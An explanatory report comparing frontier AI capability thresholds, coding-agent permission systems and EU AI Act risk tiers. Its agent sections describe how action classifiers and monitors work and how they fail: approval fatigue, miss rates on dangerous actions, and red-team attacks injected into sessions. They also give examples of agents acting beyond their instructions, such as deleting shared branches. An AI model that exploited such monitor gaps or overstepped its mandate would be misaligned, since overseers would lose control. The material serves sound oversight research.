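In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling it out required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Nine months later METR, a group that evaluates AI models, cast doubt on a similar conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

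On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

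Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns the company's research as a whole and the other a single model. Version 3.4 requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without having any model that requires the review.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

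Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company works out how a model without safeguards could lead to severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. It has set levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

Google DeepMind covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons with the same critical capability level. A model reaches this level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm at a severe scale. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for models that create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm.

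Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If a new model passes the threshold in tests of biological weapons knowledge, for example, specialists assess how close it is to the critical level. If it has reached that level, the company adds safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before a general release, so the release falls in the escalation-required tier.

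The company can meanwhile keep developing the model and using it internally, because safeguards against misuse are required only for external release. It must still secure the weights. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, notes that the new standard adds measures against insider threats, whereas Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders in 2025.

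The governance body can also consider other companies' models. If a competitor's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is based on the same reasoning, but OpenAI treats it as an exception with special conditions, while Google DeepMind treats it as an ordinary consideration in release decisions.

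### Why Google held back Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, but did not release it to the public. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts would receive it, to keep hackers from misusing it. Google also gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

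Vetted experts got Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the company's early-access scheme, which is meant to let defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies strengthen their defences before new threats arrive. The model became available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

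Google's stated concern was hacking, so its biological threshold does not explain the delay. Its critical capability level for cyberattacks cannot fully explain the delay either. A model at that level needs safeguards and internal approval, but the framework sets no waiting period and does not require Google to give defenders access first. It does allow Google to treat a small private release as less risky than a public one. The staged release therefore looks like a broader judgment that defenders should have the model before attackers could use it. Thirteen days is little time to repair software, so the head start was probably modest.

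Google also had to prepare safeguards for the public version. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers assessments of the model against the critical capability levels and tests of how well its cybersecurity and biological safeguards resist jailbreaks.

### The biological thresholds compared

Anthropic's two weapons thresholds and Google DeepMind's critical level differ in whose ability the model raises, by how much, and compared with what:

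| | Anthropic: existing kinds of weapon | Anthropic: novel weapons | Google DeepMind: critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose ability** | People with a basic technical background | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | People or groups with low to medium resources |
| **How much help** | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, a potentially catastrophic weapon | Enough to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale |
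| **Baseline** | The tools of 2023, according to the 2025 safeguards report | The best AI models of 2023 | No generative AI |

Anthropic's first threshold depends on people's knowledge, while Google DeepMind's depends on their resources. A professional virologist with little money could count as a low-resource actor for Google DeepMind, but has far more than the basic training in Anthropic's definition. A rich amateur would fit Anthropic's definition but might fall outside Google DeepMind's.

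Neither company gives a number for how much help is required. Google DeepMind refers to expected harm, which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be. Suppose a model adds one in 10,000 to the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The attack would be severe, but expected deaths would rise by only ten. The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" could describe either the 100,000 deaths or the ten, so the company still has to decide how small an increase in probability matters.

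Anthropic and Google DeepMind also measure uplift against different baselines. Google DeepMind counts help that a 2023 chatbot could already give as uplift, but Anthropic does not, so Google DeepMind's threshold is easier to reach in this respect. Both baselines are fixed, like OpenAI's.

An uplift study designed for one company's threshold would therefore not directly test the other's. To test Anthropic's first threshold, researchers would recruit people with basic science training and give the comparison group the tools available in 2023. To test Google DeepMind's, they would choose participants or scenarios according to resources and have the comparison group work without generative AI.

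## AI agents: actions that are allowed, need approval or are blocked

Capability thresholds apply to a whole model. When a model works as an agent, someone must also decide which individual actions it may take, because even an ordinary skill, such as deleting files, can do serious damage.

Anthropic publishes detailed documentation for Claude Code, an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer.

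### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent act without asking, an ask rule makes it wait for the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. Anthropic explains that a more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

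A programmer who uses Amazon's cloud service might write this list:

| List | Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | `Bash(npm test *)` | Running the project's tests |
| **Allow** | `Bash(aws s3 ls)` | Listing what is in cloud storage |
| **Ask** | `Bash(git push *)` | Sending changes to the team's shared copy of the code |
| **Deny** | `Bash(aws *)` | All commands to Amazon's cloud service |

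"Bash" is the tool that runs typed commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

Suppose Claude finishes a change and runs `npm test`. Only an allow rule matches, so the tests start at once. Claude then tries to push its work with `git push origin main`. An ask rule matches, so Claude Code shows the user the command and waits. If the user refuses, they can give a reason, which Claude takes into account as it continues working.

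Finally, Claude tries `aws s3 ls`. The command only reads a list, and the programmer wrote an allow rule for it, but the deny rule also matches and takes priority. To permit the command, the programmer would have to replace the broad ban with narrower ones. The fixed order is inconvenient here, but it prevents anyone from weakening a ban by adding an exception and forgetting about it.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code requests approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, but it runs a built-in set of read-only commands without approval.

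Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. A written instruction never to push code affects what Claude tries to do, but not what Claude Code permits. But the rules match the text of a command, not its effect, and Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". For firmer limits, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses a command can reach.

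### What an administrator can override

In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can deploy managed settings, which take precedence over user and project settings. A developer can make the organisation's rules stricter but not looser, so Claude Code blocks an action the organisation denies even if the developer allows it. It also blocks an action the developer has banned, even if the project's settings allow it.

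Administrators can also make Claude Code ignore all permission rules except the organisation's, and can switch off the modes in which it asks the user for permission less often.

A downloaded project may contain its own settings file with permission rules for Claude Code. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately, but it applies the allow rules only after the user has had a chance to review them and has chosen to trust the folder.

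### Approval fatigue

An ask rule protects people only if they read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. It reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

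Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they examine a proposal for a whole task more closely than a single command among hundreds.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

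The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at risk, and they may have tired faster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers letting its agent run longer. The experiment is good evidence that attention falls as prompts accumulate, but the 13.6% figure may be too low for professionals protecting their own systems.

Fatigue also leads people to loosen their settings. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. OpenAI saw similar problems with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switched to full access, wrote overly broad rules, or approved commands they did not fully understand. Frequent prompts can therefore leave a system less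 protected than a few well-chosen ones.

One remedy is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions outside it. Another is to have a second AI system review those actions.

### A classifier that judges each action in context

Anthropic's version is called auto mode. The company made it the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and later for every plan. Deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow rules still apply first. Claude Code then allows most file reads and edits inside the project. Almost everything else goes to a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a second model that reviews actions in place of the user.

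Unlike a fixed list, the classifier can consider what the user asked for. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A fixed rule against deleting shared branches would also have stopped the agent, but it would have done so even if the user had named each branch.

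The classifier follows written descriptions, which Anthropic divides into levels. A "hard deny" blocks an action whatever the user says, and by default it covers sending private data to outsiders. A "soft deny" blocks destructive actions unless the user authorises them by describing them exactly. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite the history of the shared code, but "clean up the repo" does not.

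The classifier is less suitable for company-wide bans because a developer can add an exception that overrides the organisation's soft deny. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to use an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. It works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

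| Error | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless actions blocked** | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Overeager actions missed** | 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Data leaks missed** | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this to avoid interrupting people, whereas with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers it accepted many false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests.

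The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite shared history.

Anthropic considers this error rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

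Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic has since used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the miss rate does not measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

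OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected seven. After the rejections, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

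The drop from 720 interruptions to three measures convenience, but it does not show whether all 713 approvals were right. To test safety, OpenAI used artificial cases of overeager behaviour, and the reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of them.

Both companies' agents return to a human if they are repeatedly refused. Claude Code resumes asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Claude Code also has special protection against deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode at the terminal, the user normally has two minutes to respond to a request for such a deletion. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses it.

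### Confirming purchases and messages

Consumer agents use simpler lists because most users cannot be expected to write rules. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions, refuses disallowed tasks, and requires the user to watch while it works on certain websites.

When ChatGPT needs approval to act through a connected app, such as an email account, the user may be able to approve one action, allow future low-risk actions, or always allow supported actions. A user who chooses "always allow" for sending email approves messages they have not yet seen. OpenAI does not offer "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review, or to members of organisation-managed workspaces. A saved approval also does not override the workspace's restrictions.

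Payments have stricter checks. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, shop for users in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

A fingerprint is good evidence that the card's owner approved the purchase, though not that they read the order. It is still likely to work better than most approval prompts in a coding session, because people buy things less often than a coding agent runs commands, and they can understand a price without technical knowledge. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time. If people could set a monthly budget and let the agent spend within it, purchases would move from the escalation-required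 tier to the restricted one.

### When a monitor flags GPT-6 Astra

Prompts and classifiers usually act before an agent does something. OpenAI also monitors agents running on GPT-6 Astra while they work, and can interrupt a task it had already allowed. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model has misunderstood its instructions, particularly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes.

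In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may pause the task and show the user what the monitor found. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises the user to compare the findings with what they intended and with the agent's recent actions. If the user considers the actions safe and the option to continue is available, they can resume the task. The monitor stays on and may pause it again. In some cases, including on mobile, OpenAI cannot give a detailed explanation and ends the chat permanently.

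When the monitor stops a conversation in a product that another business has built on Astra through OpenAI's API, the business's software receives an error, and there is no general way to resume. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells the business to stop any further actions, keep its records, and have the responsible user or operator review the work. This response probably differs from the one in ChatGPT because OpenAI controls the ChatGPT screen and can ask the user a question there, but cannot know whether anyone is watching another company's software.

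A flag does not prove that the agent did anything wrong, and the monitor can miss real problems. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the task does not undo it. For example, a user may review a paused task only after the agent has deleted a file, whereas an ask rule would have required their approval before the deletion. OpenAI advises businesses to keep human approval for consequential actions even when they use the monitor.

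### Does a user's click count as escalation?

An agent works on the user's behalf, so the user has authority over it. When Claude Code asks before pushing code, it refers that individual decision to the user, who can refuse. This is escalation in a limited sense, and it can catch an agent that has misunderstood its task.

A user's approval offers little protection against that user's own bad judgment or intentions, because the person approving the action is the one who wanted the work done. By contrast, the EU's rules on live facial recognition put the decision outside the police force, and the US military requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. An administrator can make Claude Code ask before every push, but the developer using it still decides whether to approve.

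In Codex, a user can approve a rejected action for one more attempt, but the AI reviewer checks it again and may still reject it if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial. An organisation can write part of this policy. The AI reviewer then counts the user's approval as only one piece of evidence and makes the final decision under the organisation's rules. Because no person in authority examines the case, this is closer to a prohibition than to escalation. The same is true when OpenAI's monitor stops a conversation in the API, since a human can review what happened but generally cannot restart the conversation.

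Auto mode does protect one form of review by a second person. By default, its classifier blocks Claude from merging a code change that no human has approved, and from approving its own changes. If a team requires a colleague to approve each change, the decision goes to someone who did not give the agent its instructions. The colleague can also judge the finished change as a whole, which is more like reviewing a plan than answering dozens of permission prompts a day.

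## The EU AI Act: banned practices, high-risk uses and powerful models

The European Union's AI Act is a law, so AI companies cannot rewrite it whenever they choose, as they can their own catalogues. It mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. For example, an employer may not use software that infers emotions from workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but must follow the rules for high-risk systems.

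The main exception is a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included only the risk levels for systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added the chapter on models.

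The levels for systems are as follows:

| Level | What it covers | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned** | Ten practices | Nobody may sell or use AI for them, apart from written exceptions | 2 February 2025; the two newest, 2 December 2026 |
| **High-risk: listed uses** | Specific uses in eight areas, such as recruitment | Allowed if the system meets requirements on data, records, accuracy and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
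| **High-risk: regulated products** | AI in products such as medical devices | Broadly the same requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| **Transparency** | Chatbots, AI-generated media and some other systems | People must be able to tell that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| **Everything else** | Most AI systems | Almost no obligations | – |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on listed high-risk uses were due to begin. Legislators postponed those rules by 16 months because the technical standards and national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. They also postponed the rules for regulated products by a year.

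### The ten bans

The original text of Article 5, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in a way that causes significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to similar effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
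- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using people's biometric data to deduce their race, politics, religion, trade union membership or sexuality
- live facial recognition, or similar remote identification, by police in public places, with exceptions

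The bans have important qualifications. Police may not use software to label someone a likely burglar because of their personality, but they may use it to help a person assess a suspect's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts.

The Digital Omnibus added bans on making child sexual abuse material and on making realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Legislators were responding to "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked. Many general-purpose image generators could make such pictures too, so the new text has to define when the bans apply to them.

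A company may not sell a system intended for this purpose. It also may not sell a general system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A person or business using the system breaks the ban only by making the prohibited material with it. The ban explicitly allows companies to develop the underlying technical ability.

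The ban can therefore apply to one image generator but not to an equally capable one with better safeguards. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or make it sufficiently less likely, even when users try to get around them. A filter that is good enough today may not be in two years, so a system can become prohibited if its developer doesn't update its safeguards.

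### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition includes an escalation-required case. For example, police might believe a kidnapper is taking a child through a railway station and want to check the faces of everyone who passes the cameras.

Police can use live facial recognition only in a member state that has passed a law allowing it. Each state can permit it for all, some or none of the purposes listed in Article 5. Without such a law, the ban has no exceptions and no judge can authorise police to use the technology.

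The purpose must also be on the Act's list. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, which covers the search for the child. They may try to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for a suspect in a crime on a separate list, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, so they could not search for shoplifters.

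The police force must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It must then convince a judge or independent authority that this particular search is necessary and proportionate. The judge or authority must consider objective evidence and limit the search to the time, place and people strictly necessary. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for.

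Under the 24-hour emergency rule, police can start using the system before they have authorisation and register it late. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya contains no similar exception for the rights assessment, so a force that might need the emergency rule would be wise to complete the assessment in advance. Deleting the data after a refusal limits the harm, but by then the cameras may have scanned thousands of passers-by, and police may already have acted on a match.

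Police must report each use to two national regulators, which send the Commission annual figures that include the number of requests decided and their outcomes. These figures should show whether judges ever refuse a request. If judges approve every request, their review adds little protection, as when a user accepts every prompt from a coding agent.

The authorisation rule covers only live identification. Systems that search recorded footage for a face are generally classed as high-risk, a less strictly controlled category, although the consequences can be just as serious for the person identified.

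### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under EU laws on goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

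The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, software that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally not count, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would. The route also no longer covers products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Legislators moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

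The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the list is exhaustive and that only the specific uses on it count, not every use in these areas.

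The Act classifies a system by the purpose its developer intends, as described in the developer's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, by contrast, make human review one of the conditions for allowing a sensitive use. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a system with a reviewer must still meet all the other requirements.

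High-risk uses belong in the restricted tier, because a developer that meets the requirements does not need a regulator's permission for each use. Developers check their own compliance for most of the uses listed in Annex III. At present, only biometric systems on that list can require an outside assessor.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

A recruiter might use a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and lists the five best candidates. Recruitment and selection are on the Annex III list, and the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of draft examples, classifies almost exactly this tool as high-risk. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but it is a primary input to their decision, and the tool could rank women or disabled applicants lower.

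The company selling the tool might try to use the exemption in Article 6(3). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* reproduces the current text, under which a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. It must also meet one of four conditions. In the table, the second example is hypothetical and the others come from the Commission:

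| Condition | A recruitment tool that could qualify |
|---|---|
| **Performs a narrow procedural task** | Schedules interviews, or checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register |
| **Improves work a person has already completed** | Corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview notes |
| **Detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result** | Audits anonymised hiring records for bias |
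| **Prepares for an assessment** | Puts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search |

The ranking tool does not qualify, because it materially influences who gets an interview. The rule on profiling would also disqualify it, even if the seller argued that ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision.

Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The European Commission applies this rule to software that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk. A tool that scores candidates on their skills and likely fit evaluates them in much the same way.

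If the seller removed the ranking and kept the searchable database, the Commission would exempt the tool. Adding a "best match" button would probably make it high-risk again. The conditions for exemption are so hard to tell apart that the Commission's draft calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the condition on preparatory tasks.

Splitting the product into two programs, one to extract the information and one to rank it, would not help either. The draft guidelines treat parts that work together towards a listed purpose as a single system, and apply the same principle to AI agents that coordinate their actions. But if the company sold similar matching software to job seekers to rank vacancies, the tool would fall outside Annex III, because the candidate would control it and no employer would see the results.

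The developer itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in the EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. This approach takes much less work than having officials approve every interview scheduler, but it lets a company with a financial interest in the answer make the first decision. The public register gives authorities a list of exemptions to check.

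*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemption may be narrower than many developers expect. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May, so companies do not yet have a settled interpretation. *Draft high risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

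If a developer lawfully puts a clearly high-risk ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the requirements apply only after a significant change to its design. New customers can keep buying the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### Transparency duties and everything else

Some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and developers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. People and businesses that publish deepfakes must generally disclose that the content is artificial. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that these duties still apply from 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules. Developers whose generative systems were already on the market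 had until 2 December to add the marks.

These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk rules. The developer of a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers must ensure that applicants are told it is an AI system, and must also meet the high-risk requirements once they take effect.

Everything else, such as a spam filter or a program that assigns desks in an office, is in the allowed tier. This tier carries almost no obligations, and WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) describes it as having none. However, organisations that supply or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so organisations no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

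### The 10²⁵ presumption for general-purpose models

All developers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documenting how they trained the model, though the rules are lighter for many open-source models. Developers of models that present "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission defines systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. This standard changes as the technology advances, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure uplift against fixed baselines.

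Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Such capabilities are hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform on numbers.

Developers can estimate this figure before training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it.

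The European Commission's *Article 52* gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition, or after they learn that it will. Developers will often learn this before the model meets the condition. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that they allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

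When it notifies the Commission, the developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments should concern the model's capabilities. For example, a developer might show that a very large model trained only on weather data and related text performs poorly at everything else. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

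The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* sets out the criteria, which include how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

Training compute is easier to verify than uplift, and a company cannot lower it by choosing a more favourable test. But it measures only what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is meant to fill this gap, but it works only if the Commission identifies those models. American export controls have also used computing power as a threshold, with similar difficulties.

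### The tiers that developers define for themselves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not the Act itself, divides systemic risk into levels. The Code is a voluntary document, published in July 2025, that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it with the Commission's support.

The safety chapter of the Code asks each developer to define risk tiers for its models. Developers must base the tiers on capabilities but may add other factors, such as how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer defines in advance what would be more dangerous. Developers also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, leave room for error, and proceed with a model only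 if they judge its risk acceptable.

The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Thresholds like Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's on biological weapons are also difficult to measure, because they don't quantify how much help is too much.

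The Code therefore lets a regulator inspect companies' voluntary thresholds, but the companies still choose where to set them. Two developers could both comply while using different tiers for the same danger. Signing the Code also does not create a legal presumption of compliance. For this reason, the European Union removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act, and the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether each code is adequate.

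### Who can change each list

Legislators kept the power to change the bans and delegated most of the other lists to the Commission:

| List or threshold | Who can change it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Banned practices** | Parliament and the Council, by passing a new law | The Commission reviews the list every year but cannot change it |
| **Regulated products** | Parliament and the Council | The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate product law |
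| **Annex III uses** | The Commission | New uses must fall within the eight areas and be at least as risky as those already listed |
| **Article 6(3) conditions** | The Commission | It needs concrete and reliable evidence, and may not lower overall protection |
| **10²⁵ threshold** | The Commission | It must update the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| **Criteria for designating models** | The Commission | Same veto as for its other changes |
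| **Tiers under the Code of Practice** | Each developer | The Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate |

The Commission makes its changes through delegated acts. Parliament or the Council can block one by objecting within three months, which they can extend by another three. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make these changes. This process is faster than passing a law but slower than changing a company policy, which a company can do overnight.

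The Omnibus shows how the slower route works. The 2024 text did not explicitly ban nudification apps, and the Commission could not add a ban by itself. Parliament and the Council had to agree on the wording, and the ban took effect nearly two years after the first eight. The slower process gave companies notice of the change and prevented any single official from imposing or removing a ban. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". This is fair for Annex III, where legislators left the listed uses as they were and gave companies a later deadline, but the changes to product rules and bans were substantial.

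### Do lists of uses suit general-purpose models?

The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same chatbot can write a poem, summarise a medical file and rank job applicants. If the developer's documents exclude recruitment, the chatbot is not a high-risk recruitment system, even if it could rank applicants well.

Suppose an employer pastes 50 CVs into that chatbot every week and asks for the best five. By using the system for a high-risk purpose, the employer takes over the developer's legal role and duties. It would have to document and test a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. The original developer would normally have to help, but the Omnibus excuses the developer if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore reduce its obligations by adding a sentence to its terms, and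 a small firm using the chatbot may not know that it has taken on the developer's duties.

The lists of banned practices in Article 5 and high-risk uses in Annex III also omit some of the dangers that most worry AI companies, such as helping someone write ransomware or grow a pathogen. The Act addresses these risks almost entirely through its rules for powerful models, which do not cover a capable model below the compute threshold unless the Commission designates it. Criminal law still applies to the person who carries out the attack.

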